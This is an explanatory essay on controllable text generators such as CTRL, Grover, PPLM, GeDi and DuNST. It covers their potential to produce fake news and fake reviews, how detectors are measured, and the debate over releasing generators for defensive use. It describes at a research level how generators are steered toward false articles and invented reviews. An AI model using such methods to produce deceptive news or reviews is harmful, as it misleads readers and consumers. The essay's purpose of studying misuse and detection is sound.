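# Controllable text generators: the risk of fake news and fake reviews, and the use of synthetic text to train detectors

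## Text generators, fake news, fake reviews and detectors

A controllable text generator is a language model that lets its user choose attributes of the text it produces, such as sentiment, topic, style or level of toxicity. Researchers build these models for benign purposes, including stylistic writing and avoiding abusive language. They often warn that the same control could be used to produce fake news or fake product reviews, but add that these synthetic fakes could help train detectors.

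Feng, Yi and colleagues (2022) introduced *DuNST*, a method for training a controllable generator when labelled examples are few. They wrote in their ethics statement that, because the method improves control, it will probably yield "more plausible texts" of the kind found in fake news and movie reviews, which people could use to spread disinformation. They added that the same texts could also serve as extra training data, and so might improve fake-news detection and fact-checking models, but they did not mention detecting fake reviews. The paper does not test either prediction. Its experiments concern the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news texts and the toxicity of completions.

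### Generators and classifiers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens that came before. After "The hotel room was", it might give 20% to "clean", 5% to "dirty" and next to nothing to "Tuesday". To write, the model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is the product of the steps:

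P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token in a large body of existing text more probable, by minimising the sum of −log P over those tokens. This sum does not depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence that resembles the training text scores just as well as a true one.

Control adds an attribute label y as an input, so that each step becomes P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁, y). Setting y to "negative" should make "dirty" more probable and "clean" less probable. Researchers then measure control accuracy with a separate classifier, either as the share of generated texts it judges to have the requested attribute or as an F1 score (explained below). Feng and colleagues trained such classifiers on the full human-labelled datasets for sentiment and topic. A high score means that the "negative" reviews read as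 negative, but it doesn't measure whether a reader would believe them.

A text classifier works in the opposite direction, taking in text and outputting a label. Its developers collect texts that are already labelled, for example as "fake" or "genuine". The classifier assigns a probability to each label, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the correct one. The developers then test it on labelled texts that they held back from training. The classifier learns whatever features separate the labels in its training set. If every fake example came from one website and carried that site's name, the classifier could rely on the name alone. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the detector is meant to recognise, is called a shortcut.

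Labeled machine-generated texts are synthetic training data, and adding them to real examples is one form of data augmentation. In *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains*, Liu and Poesio (2025) describe the hope that a larger and more varied training set makes a better classifier.

### What makes news or a review fake

Researchers have no agreed definition of fake news. *Measuring Falseness in News Articles based on Concealment and Overstatement* (2024) notes this and instead uses "false news", meaning incorrect information that journalists produce. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, used "fake news" for otherwise trustworthy articles into which an attacker has inserted false statements. The definition that works best for judging text generators is text in the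 form of news that contains false claims and whose author or sender means to deceive. This covers text written by a person or a machine, but excludes a reporter's honest mistakes.

A fake-news label often has to cover a whole article in which nearly everything is true, even though anyone can in principle check a single claim against the facts. Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, analysed around 40 articles with false claims from untrustworthy sites. More than 55% of them mixed accurate and inaccurate information, and in those articles all but one or two claims were factual. Low-quality articles also mix fact and opinion, according to *VeraCT Scan* (2024), and fact-checkers need evidence from the right period. To check a 2015 article about income growth since 2001, for example, they need the figures for exactly those years.

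Sometimes there is no reliable evidence yet to check a news item against. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) introduces a test set of 3,487 news items from June 2024 to September 2025, drawn from outlets such as NBC News and BBC News. The researchers hid the original source, searched for evidence elsewhere and judged the results by hand for a random sample of 100 items. The search found nothing reliable for 37 of them, about twice the share in older test sets.

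Reviews pose a different problem, because verifying one means checking an event in the reviewer's life. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, explains that British law treats a review as fake if it purports to be based on a person's genuine experience but is not. A review is not fake merely because it is harsh or unfair. The US rule, which the Federal Trade Commission attached to its *Warning Letter* (2025), forbids businesses to write or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did.

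Definitions of fake reviews differ. Liu and Poesio call a review fake if it does not reflect the reviewer's real subjective opinion, whereas FTC staff say that the US rule covers misstated experiences but not misstated opinions. A diner who ate the meal, disliked it and wrote "I loved this place" has written a fake review under Liu and Poesio's definition but not under the US rule. Experience is the more practical test because a booking record can at least show that somebody stayed at a hotel.

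The text itself reveals much less about whether a review is fake. "The bed was soft and the staff were kind" reads the same whether or not the writer slept there. Liu and Poesio report that when Ott and colleagues asked people in 2011 to tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones, the best of them reached 65% accuracy, compared with 85% for a machine-learning algorithm. So wording can help identify fakes, at least in a dataset whose fakes came from a crowdsourcing platform. The warning signs that FTC staff list for businesses mostly concern things other than wording, including reviews that appear too soon after purchase, an unusual burst of reviews in a short time, and descriptions of the wrong product.

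### Authorship, truth and honesty

A machine-text detector predicts whether a machine or a person wrote a text. A fake-news detector predicts whether a news text is false or deceptive, and a fake-review detector predicts whether a review reflects real experience. These tasks are easy to conflate, which causes a lot of confusion about synthetic text.

A machine-written news story can be true, as when a program drafts an accurate weather report from official data. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram, a commercial machine-text detector, on about 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. The detector labelled 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated, and weather stories had the highest average AI score of any topic. These figures rest on the detector's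 labels, not on disclosures by the newspapers, but outside testing put Pangram's false-positive rate at 0.08%, far too low to account for the total. A correct flag on a weather report means that a machine wrote it, not that it is fake news. People can also write fake news without a text generator, for example by inventing a quotation, and a detector that labels such an article human-written is correct.

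Authorship and accuracy are somewhat related, however. In the same audit, articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely than human-labelled ones to contain hallucinated claims, false details that a model can produce without anyone intending them. Machine authorship is therefore a reason to check an article, though it does not show an intent to deceive.

An AI-generated review can describe a real experience, as when a hotel guest has a chatbot turn their notes into paragraphs. Tripadvisor (2025) counts fraudulent and AI-generated reviews separately. It reported stopping 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, and 54% of the fraud was "review boosting", in which owners, employees or their associates praise the business. It also reported removing 214,000 AI-generated reviews, which it said was both to prevent misleading content and to spare users a "sea of sameness".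 The second reason is about dull prose, so it applies as much to the honest guest's review as to a fraudulent one.

Machine text has many benign uses beyond these examples. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) mentions machine translation and help with grammar, and advises anyone who treats machine authorship as a sign of low credibility to consider the context. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for checking online content whose detector is aimed only at malicious machine text. However, the tool displays how likely it is that a machine generated the text, so the user still has to judge the purpose. Schuster and colleagues argued in 2019 that once auto-completion is widely used, the label "machine-generated" might give no indication of whether a text deserves trust. *An Overview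 on Language Models* (2023) suggests that people may care more about whether a text is true than about who or what wrote it. Truth is probably also harder to detect than authorship without checking facts.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers use the same few measures to score every detector, whichever question it addresses, but a detector's scores on these measures can differ widely when fakes are rare. Around 8% of the reviews that people submitted to Tripadvisor in 2024 were fake, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 reviews, of which 80 are fake.

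| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake review | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Genuine review | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here (64 + 874) / 1,000, or 93.8%. This is only slightly better than the 92% that a detector would score by never flagging anything. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake, 64 / 110, or 58%. The other 46 flagged reviews come from honest customers, whom the detector wrongly treats as fraudulent. Recall is the share of fake reviews that the detector catches, 64 / 80, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 67%.

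F1 can also be averaged across classes. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight. For the table above it is 82%, because the detector does much better on genuine reviews (97%) than on fake ones. Weighting each class by its size gives 94%. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* reports a similar gap for its machine-text detector, with a macro-F1 of 0.85 and a weighted F1 of 0.94.

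Many detectors output a score and flag items that score above a chosen threshold. AUC measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake item a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Precision also depends on the share of fakes in the test set. If the hypothetical detector is tested on 500 fake and 500 genuine reviews, with the same recall and the same 5% rate of false alarms, its precision rises from 58% to 94%. A balanced test can therefore overstate how precise a detector will be where fakes are uncommon.

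### Why labelled fakes are scarce

Fake news detectors need labelled examples, which are slow to collect. Huang and McKeown point out that untrustworthy sites also publish true stories, so somebody has to check every claim in every article gathered from them. Articles with false claims also often disappear soon after posting. Fact-checking websites offer ready-made verdicts, but each verdict takes a lot of manual work, so datasets built on them stay small. *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (2025) adds that human checkers are inconsistent and that fake news keeps changing, so any collection of past examples becomes outdated.

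Existing fake news datasets tend to be imbalanced. *From Scarcity to Capability* (2025) describes a Bangla dataset of about 60,000 articles, of which 47,000 were authentic, even though its creators drew on six fact-checking platforms and tried to find more fakes.

Researchers who study fake reviews face the same shortage, in their case because almost nobody can see whether the reviewer used the product. Liu and Poesio describe the workarounds. Early researchers asked students to give true and false accounts on set topics, and others turned to crowdsourcing. Ott and colleagues used crowdsourcing to collect 800 fake hotel reviews, which they compared with 800 truthful ones, but crowdsourced fakes differ noticeably from those that real fraudsters post. Amazon, Yelp and TripAdvisor have released their own data, but it covers only some kinds of review and few languages.

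A controllable generator can produce any number of fakes, each labelled according to what the developer requested. Some of these labels will be wrong, because a news generator instructed to produce false statements sometimes produces true ones. Huang and McKeown therefore recruited about 400 crowd workers to look for evidence on their generated sentences, and kept only the sentences that the workers found to be inaccurate. The resulting dataset has 2,256 examples.

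## How a generator is steered towards a sentiment, topic or style

*A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) classes control over sentiment, topic and toxicity as semantic control, distinct from control over a text's structure or the particular words it must contain. The survey describes semantic control as the reverse of tasks such as sentiment classification. Researchers have used this relationship either by training the generator with the label as part of its input, or by using a classifier to steer an existing generator towards the label as it writes, without changing the generator itself.

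Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2022 and are no longer widely used, because people usually steer a current language model by telling it in plain words what to write. The older methods still show most clearly what control consists of. One of them is DuNST, the generator that prompted Feng and colleagues' remarks about fake news.

### Labels in the training text

The most direct method is to put the label at the start of every training text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this in *CTRL* with 140 GB of text from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, news sites, Reddit and other sources. Each passage began with a "control code" for its source or genre, such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror", and reviews could also carry their star rating. The 1.63-billion-parameter model learned to predict each token from the code and the preceding tokens. Nobody had to label the texts by hand, because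 each text's code came from its source.

To use the model, a person types a code and, if they like, the first few words. After the opening "A knife", the code "Horror" produced a stabbing scene and "Reviews" produced a review by a satisfied customer whose husband cuts up meat. With a rating of 1.0 and no opening, the model wrote a complaint about a flimsy case bought for a daughter. Neither the case nor the daughter existed, so the text would be a fake review if someone posted it as a review.

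Web addresses also worked as codes. Keskar and colleagues made up addresses in CNN's format that contained a date and the words "us president meets british pm". For September 2007 the model wrote that George W. Bush had met Tony Blair, and for September 2018 that Donald Trump and Theresa May had met for the first time. Both stories have the right president and tone but are wrong, because Blair had left office in June 2007 and Trump and May first met in January 2017.

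The researchers said that the model does not distinguish true statements from false ones and learns only which statements go with which sources. They also ran it in reverse, giving it a sentence and ranking the sources by how closely the sentence resembled them. Reddit's science forum was among the top three sources for both "Global warming is a lie." and "Global warming is a real phenomenon."

Grover, a news generator, uses more detailed labels. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) treated an article as five fields: website domain, date, authors, headline and body. They trained the model on 120 GB of news from 5,000 domains, marking the start and end of each field. For each training article, they split the fields at random into two groups, and the model learned to predict the first group and then the second. They also left out some fields at random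 so that the model could work when fields were missing.

Grover can generate any field from the others. The five fields can be ordered in 120 ways, which is a lot for a model to learn. The researchers split the fields into two groups and kept a standard order within each, which reduced the possibilities to 32.

In the paper's main example, the user supplies a domain, a date and a headline that links vaccines to autism. The model receives these and a marker for the start of the body, then writes until it produces the end marker. It can then generate an author and, finally, a new headline that fits the article better. The domain sets the style, so an anti-vaccine article can imitate the New York Times. The headline gives the user more control than a sentiment label does, because the user can choose the false claim.

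Zellers and colleagues measured the effect of the fields with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Giving Grover the other four fields reduced its perplexity on the bodies of real articles by 0.6 to 0.9, and the largest version reached 8.7. The fields therefore help somewhat, but Grover still predicts the body mostly from the preceding text.

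### Steering an existing model

Training a model like CTRL is expensive. It took about two weeks on 256 processor cores, and the codes are fixed once training ends. A cheaper approach combines an ordinary language model with a classifier:

P(x | y) ∝ P(x) × P(y | x)^λ

P(x) is the probability that the language model assigns to a text x, and P(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to attribute y given that text. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent λ sets the strength of control. At 0, the classifier has no influence. At 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Above 1, the classifier has more influence than it would under Bayes' rule.

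Suppose a language model gives "great" and "awful" the same probability after "The film was", and the user wants a positive review. The classifier gives "The film was great" a 0.9 probability of being positive and "The film was awful" 0.1. The odds of "great" over "awful" become 9 to 1 with λ = 1, and 0.9² to 0.1², or 81 to 1, with λ = 2.

Running a classifier on every candidate token at every step would be very slow, because a generator's vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens.

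*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that adjusts the language model's internal activations instead of scoring candidates one by one. These activations are the numbers in which the model stores the text so far. Before each new token, PPLM calculates how a small change in those numbers would raise the probability of the attribute, makes three to ten such changes, and then recomputes the probabilities of the next token. The language model was the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The classifier could be just a list of topic words or a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. Steering towards a list of science words also made related words outside the list more likely.

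*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a smaller model with control codes, built like CTRL, as the classifier. At each step, the smaller model predicts the next token twice, once under the code "positive" and once under "negative". A token that is much more probable under "positive" is evidence of a positive text, and GeDi uses Bayes' rule to compute, for all candidate tokens at once, the probability that the text is positive. With a large GPT-2, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

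Comparing the two codes also cancels out whatever they have in common. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the comparison does little to make the word more likely. Krause and colleagues tested this on the openings of 50 book chapters. When the guide generated the continuations itself, raters thought 61% to 65% of them resembled film reviews. When the same guide steered GPT-2, this fell to between 2% and 7%. The sentiment learned from reviews still carried over to this different kind of writing. On a five-point scale of positivity, raters gave an average of 3.65 to the texts steered to be positive and 1.98 to those steered to be negative, compared with 3.18 for unsteered GPT-2.

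### Why stronger control tends to cost fluency

In the formula, P(x) is higher for text that reads naturally, and P(y | x) is higher for text that the classifier assigns to y. As λ rises, P(y | x) can outweigh P(x).

For example, after the words "The soup was", the language model might give "warm" a probability of 40% and "masterpiece", which is ungrammatical there, only 0.1%. The classifier might give them a 0.6 and a 0.99 chance of being positive. With λ = 1, "warm" is still about 240 times as likely as "masterpiece". At λ = 12 they are about equally likely, and at λ = 30 "masterpiece" is more than 8,000 times as likely as "warm", so the text becomes clearly positive but ungrammatical.

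PPLM showed a milder version of this. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards a sentiment, the share of texts that human judges found to have that sentiment rose from 19.3% to 39.6%, while average fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Generating several steered texts, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one that the classifier scored highest raised the share to 73.7% and brought fluency back to 3.29. PPLM already limits the steering by penalising large departures from the original model's predictions and, in a final step, mixing the original and steered probabilities. The researchers warn that without these limits, the text soon becomes unrealistic and merely fools the classifier.

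How much steering lowers quality varies a lot with the method and the attribute. GeDi used an exponent of 30, which would be far too high in the soup example, but its guide averages the evidence over the length of the text so far, so a single word late in a text usually moves the classifier's probability much less. Steering towards business news raised relevance from 1.95 to 4.41 out of 5 and lowered linguistic quality from 3.44 to 3.21 out of 4. For sports, relevance rose from 1.31 to 3.81 and quality barely changed. Steering away from toxicity did not reduce quality in the final version. An earlier version sometimes stopped in mid-sentence, probably because the guide could not give a high probability that a text was harmless until the text had ended. Krause and colleagues fixed this by making the guide start from the assumption that a text was not toxic.

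### How DuNST learns from few labels

DuNST returns to training on labelled text, but needs far fewer labels. For sentiment, Feng and colleagues started with 1,125 labelled film reviews, 5% of the training set, and 33,750 unlabelled ones. The method has four steps:

1. One model learns two tasks from the labelled reviews: writing a review for a given label, and predicting the label of a given review. The tasks share most of their parameters, and both pass through a short list of numbers that summarises the review's content.
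2. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled reviews. These are pseudo labels on real text.
3. The model writes new reviews for each label. These are pseudo text, and the researchers deliberately make them noisy.
4. The model trains again on the original labelled reviews, the pseudo-labelled reviews and the pseudo text. It then repeats steps 2 to 4 with its improved predictions.

Step 3 adds noise because a model that trains on its own output mostly relearns what it already writes. When the researchers retrained an ordinary GPT-2 on its own reviews, its sentiment F1 fell slightly, from 80.44 to 79.57. DuNST adds noise in two ways. It raises the "temperature" setting, which flattens the probabilities of the next token. At the researchers' temperature of 5, odds of 9 to 1 between two words become about 1.6 to 1, so unusual words appear much more often. DuNST also stores the full set of probabilities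 at each position as "soft" pseudo text. Retraining on those probabilities preserves the other likely words, which sampling a single word would discard.

The table gives the F1 scores for sentiment, multiplied by 100.

| Source of the reviews | Sentiment F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on the labelled reviews | 80.44 |
| Best rival method that also used unlabelled reviews | 90.06 |
| DuNST without pseudo-labelled real reviews | 83.41 |
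| DuNST without pseudo text | 91.83 |
| DuNST | 93.05 |
| Real reviews | 96.20 |

DuNST scored 12.6 points higher than a fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning one trained further on new data, but the closest competing method's score shows that much of this gain comes from the extra real reviews. On news topics, with 3% of the labels, DuNST scored 93.59, compared with 90.52 for the best competing method and 94.89 for real news texts. In the toxicity test, 13.7% of DuNST's completions were toxic, compared with 43.9% for fine-tuned GPT-2.

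Removing the pseudo-labelled real reviews from DuNST's training lowered the score for its writing by 9.6 points, while removing the machine-written ones lowered it by only 1.2. Feng and colleagues also measured how well DuNST classified real texts. Adding pseudo text raised its F1 from 91.8 to 91.9 for sentiment and from 87.7 to 88.8 for topic, but lowered it from 65.6 to 63.0 for toxicity. They attribute the drop to generating only toxic examples, which changed the balance of the training set. These results give little reason to expect large gains in classification from synthetic text when plenty of real text is available, even without labels, although they don't test fake-news detection.

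### What control accuracy leaves out

Control accuracy depends on the classifier used to measure it. The score of 96.20 for real reviews is below 100 because the classifier mislabels some of them. A generator could score higher than real reviews if its texts were blunter, since mixed feelings and irony are harder to classify. F1 can also make a weak generator look better than it is. GPT-2 with no extra training had an F1 of 68.50 for sentiment, although only 55.9% of its texts had the requested sentiment, and guessing would give 50%.

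Human judgements can differ sharply from the classifier's. In the tests by Dathathri and colleagues, a classifier detected the requested sentiment in 96.6% of CTRL's texts, and human judges found it in 76.7%. For a version of GPT-2 trained to write positively, the figures were 77.8% and 13.3%. The human figures are rough, because judges saw texts from two systems side by side and their standards seem to have shifted with the pairing. PPLM's score from human judges ranged from 61% to 74% across the comparisons that covered both sentiments, but that shift is far too small to explain the gap for GPT-2.

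Generated text can also match the requested sentiment or topic but make no sense. Given the opening "At 20 years old" for a positive review, DuNST continued "I was 13 when this came out". In a technology news story, it described a press conference by "Bill Murray, Microsoft's CEO". Few readers would believe that claim, but a topic classifier would not penalise the text because it is on topic.

Feng and colleagues asked five graduate students to rate generated film reviews and news texts for fluency, novelty and relevance to the label. DuNST had the highest average on all three. Nobody rated whether the texts were believable or checked whether they were true, so the results don't show that DuNST can write a convincing falsehood, which would require a plausible claim, consistent details and readers who accept them.

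### Whether published scores can be compared

Each of these papers used its own prompts and classifier, so their scores are hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran 12 systems under the same conditions, using four sets of prompts and averaging the results of three classifiers. The choice of classifier mattered a great deal. GeDi's sentiment score, for example, was 97.6% with one and 81.0% with another.

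Eight of the new scores could be compared with published ones, and five were lower. The largest drop was in the sentiment score for DExperts, from 95.4% to 50.5%. DExperts steers with one model trained on text that has the desired attribute and another trained on text that lacks it. Some scores rose, including one for topic control that went from 49.1% to 76.5%. Across the eight pairs, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

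The DExperts result is somewhat suspect, however, because a generator would score 50% by chance when there are two possible sentiments. Multi CTG, another system in the re-test, also performed almost exactly at chance, producing the right sentiment 50.1% of the time and the right one of four topics 24.9% of the time. In both cases, the control signal may not have reached the model. Leaving out DExperts raises the correlation to about 0.73. Published scores are probably a fair guide to which methods work well and which work badly, but differences of a few points between papers mean very little.

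### Plain instructions

An instruction such as "Write a negative review of this film" works much like a control code. The model predicts each token from the instruction and the text so far, so the instruction takes the place of the label y in P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁, y). The training differs, because developers fine-tune the model on many examples of instructions with suitable responses, and then usually adjust it further based on which responses people prefer. The model can then follow requests that have no control code or labelled dataset, such as one for a lukewarm review of a thriller in the voice of a retired teacher.

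Lorandi and Belz included two models of this kind, Falcon 40B and LLaMA-2 70B, both from 2023. With a bare instruction, LLaMA-2 produced the requested sentiment in 90.7% of its texts, close to the 92.6% of the best specialised method. It did much worse on topics, at 55.6% against 84.3%. When asked to include four keywords, it used at least one in 89.8% of texts but all four in only 27.6%, while a system built for that purpose always included all four. Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered LLaMA-2's scores for both sentiment and topic. Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised methods consistently outperform general-purpose models, but this applies only to the models they tested, which are several generations old.

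Instructions also require much less from the user. PPLM needs access to a model's internal activations, GeDi needs its token probabilities, and DuNST needs a labelled dataset and about eight hours of training on a specialised processor. A chatbot user only has to describe the review they want. More accurate control from a method like DuNST therefore probably adds little to what a writer of fake reviews or fake news can already do.

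## The argument that defensive use offsets the risk, and decisions that turned on it

The offset argument is that the defensive use of synthetic text fully or partly makes up for the risk that people misuse the generator. Researchers usually state it in a sentence or two, but it depends on five premises.

1. Control makes deceptive text more plausible or cheaper to produce. Experiments in which readers judge machine-written and human-written texts bear on plausibility.
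2. Deceivers could not easily get such text in another way. The evidence here is which other tools exist, and which ones people have used for propaganda and fake reviews.
3. The synthetic text improves detectors. Researchers can train detectors with and without it and compare the results, preferably on fakes that people wrote and posted, since a detector may do well only on text from the generator that trained it.
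4. Platforms run those detectors where deception spreads, such as on social networks and review sites. Platforms' own reports and outside audits of published text bear on this.
5. The defensive gain is as large as the harm and comes soon enough. No single experiment can show this. It takes counts of real misuse, set beside detectors' performance on the same material.

The first two premises concern the harm a generator adds, and the other three concern what offsets it. The second premise also matters for defenders. If any chatbot can write convincing fakes, a new generator adds little harm, but it also adds little to the defence, because people who build detectors can use the same chatbot.

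The fifth premise is demanding. In an invented example, deceivers post 100 fake reviews a day and detectors stop half, so readers see 50. A new generator then makes fakes cheaper, and deceivers post 150 a day. To get back to 50, detectors must now stop 100 of the 150, or 67%. In general, if detectors used to stop a share r of fakes and the number of fakes grows by a factor g, they must now stop at least a share 1 − (1 − r)/g to keep readers from seeing more fakes than before.

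Offsetting the risk is harder when only some sites adopt the better detector. If half of the 150 fakes go to sites that keep their old detector, those sites let through 37.5 of their 75. To keep the total at 50, the other sites can let through only 12.5 of theirs, so the better detector has to stop 83% of them. It also has to do this without flagging more honest reviews, and before the extra fakes have misled many people.

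### How researchers state the argument

In DuNST's ethics statement, Feng and colleagues predicted more plausible fakes and possibly better detectors. These predictions cover only the first and third premises. They published DuNST's code and did not discuss what other tools deceivers had, who would run the detectors, or how the two effects compared.

Among their limitations, Feng and colleagues list the open challenge of making better use of synthetic text when real text is very scarce, which casts some doubt on the third premise. When they removed the unlabelled reviews from training, adding synthetic ones raised the sentiment F1 of DuNST's writing only from 82.89 to 83.41. That score measures control rather than detection, but developers of fake-news detectors may face a similar shortage, because unlabelled news is plentiful but little of it is fake.

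Better generators can also weaken existing detectors. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (Spangher, Hua and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for steering generated news stories one sentence at a time. The user supplies a headline and a role for each sentence, such as "main event", "previous event" or "evaluation". Reporters arrange these roles in typical patterns, which an unsteered model does not follow. Two annotators with journalism experience found that 20% of the sentences in GPT-2's stories had the same role as the corresponding sentence in a real article. The figure was 89% for the best version of the new method and 93% for the real articles, though each system wrote only ten stories.

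Other researchers had used such patterns to identify misinformation, and Spangher and colleagues warned that their method might make those detectors less effective. They also warned that well-meaning users could spread details the model had made up. They did not claim that any defensive use would offset these risks. They defended the method as a step in a longer line of research and said it was not the final product they would want the public to use.

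The same generator can defeat a detector that relies on one cue and supply training examples for a detector that learns others. Whether defensive use offsets the risk therefore depends partly on how quickly defenders retrain their detectors, which the DuNST statement does not mention.

### Lessons from the life sciences

Ethicists call a technology "dual-use" if it can be used for good or harm, particularly when the harm could be great. Much of their thinking comes from biology. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile for pest control accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could use the same technique to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Concern about such research led the United States to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. Its tasks have included advising on whether to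 publish particular experiments.

Writers on dual-use research, including the bioethicist Michael Selgelid and the philosopher Seumas Miller, recommend a "web of prevention", with safeguards at several stages. Researchers and funders can decide not to start a project. Developers, journals or an independent panel can limit who receives the results. Governments can reduce the damage that misuse would do, for example by vaccinating the population.

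For text generators, the last stage includes detectors, moderation, penalties for spreading fake news, and teaching people to judge sources. The offset argument relies on detectors alone, although a deceiver can run a text through a public detector and rewrite it until it passes.

Withholding a text generator helps only until somebody else releases one that is about as good. Similarly, Leo Szilard worried about publishing his work on the nuclear chain reaction, but his caution achieved little because a French team published a similar discovery.

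The comparison with weapons has limits. Secrecy is easy to justify when a discovery could help someone cause a deadly epidemic. The case for restricting text generators is weaker and depends more on evidence of actual misuse, because fake news and fake reviews do harm that is more gradual and harder to measure, and because the generators have many everyday uses.

### Whether the defence needs a public generator

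The main objection to the offset argument is that a detector can be trained without making the generator public. Developers can produce the synthetic text themselves and share it, or share the finished detector, without giving deceivers the generator. The benefit to detection therefore counts in favour of release only to the extent that defenders could not have gained it from the text or the detector alone.

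Zellers and colleagues could argue that access to Grover helped defenders more than access to its output did, because the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. They took a copy of the model from slightly earlier in its training and taught it to label articles as human-written or machine-written. It reached 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing alternative. However, the researchers could have trained this detector themselves and let platforms submit articles to it online. Publishing the detector as a download would be riskier, since someone could probably retrain it to write articles again.

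A better reason for wide access is that deceivers can fine-tune a generator on new material, and a fixed set of sample texts will not cover every variant. Salesforce, which developed CTRL, tested this problem in *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text*. It trained a detector on 250,000 human-written and 250,000 machine-written documents, then applied it to text from generators that its researchers had fine-tuned on news or on Donald Trump's speeches. Accuracy fell to between 80.7% and 99.9%. Training on text from several generators helped, which suggests that defenders benefit from access to many generators.

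But the same research gives the objection some support. A detector trained on GPT-2's text worked relatively well on CTRL's, while one trained on CTRL's text worked poorly on GPT-2's. So defenders could probably have caught much of CTRL's output even if Salesforce had never released the model.

Another reply is that secrecy does not keep generators from determined attackers. Zellers and colleagues spent about $10,000 on collecting Grover's training data and $25,000 on training its largest version, and concluded that real adversaries could easily do the same. Governments and large companies could, though a restaurant owner who wanted a few fake reviews probably could not. Platforms and universities could also have built their own generator for training detectors, so the low cost makes release less necessary for defence as well as less dangerous.

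### Four release decisions

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, citing concerns about malicious uses such as fake news. It published only the smallest version in February 2019, then released larger ones over the next nine months while it watched for signs of misuse. In November it published the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with a detector. The staged release gave defenders time to study the weaker versions before the strongest was available.

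The delay was less effective than OpenAI had hoped. In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest model, built from OpenAI's description. OpenAI withheld its model for more than two months after that, even though anyone could download something close to it. Still, the earlier months of delay may have been useful, and the students' work shows only that skilled people with access to a lot of computing power could reproduce the model.

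Salesforce released the full version of CTRL in 2019. It had first assessed the model internally and asked outsiders to review it, including the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups. At the launch, Salesforce acknowledged that people could use CTRL to influence political and economic decisions, or harm others by attributing false statements to them. It released its detector later, so people could misuse CTRL before the detector was available.

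Salesforce said that the detector worked reasonably well on text from CTRL and GPT-2 "under some circumstances", but that it might not work as well on text from other generators. It also said that nobody had evaluated the detector on the range of text that a real platform would receive. The detector is therefore some evidence for the third premise, but none for the fourth.

Zellers and colleagues made the fullest case for release. They called releasing generators "critical" and wrote that there would be "little recourse against adversarial attacks" if generators stayed private. They gave their generator, Grover, to other researchers first and planned a public release. They also advised platforms to scan news articles when they are uploaded, as video sites scan for pornography, and to have people check the results because a detector might flag real news.

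"Little recourse" is too strong, given their own results. The alternative detectors that reached 73% accuracy did not use Grover's parameters, though they did learn from 5,000 articles that Grover had written. Defenders can therefore still build a detector, though a weaker one, if a developer keeps the generator private but shares its articles. If the developer shares neither, defenders are in a much worse position.

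Zellers and colleagues also recognised that their detectors relied mainly on statistical traces of machine writing and did not check the evidence for an article's claims. A platform that followed the advice would still have needed people to decide which machine-written articles were false.

Huang and McKeown, by contrast, withheld the generator they used for PropaNews, their collection of synthetic fake news, and published only the articles and the code for their detectors. They worried that people might use the generator to produce political fake news, false medical or financial advice, or invented evidence for legal proceedings. They thought it was acceptable for researchers to use it to produce harder training examples, but not for anyone to use its propaganda techniques in a political campaign.

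This decision is the best practical support for the objection. PropaNews improved the detection of human-written fake news, and other researchers could get that benefit without the generator. However, they cannot easily produce new examples as the news changes. The original articles include reports on the 2011 war in Libya, and a detector trained on old events may do worse on new ones.

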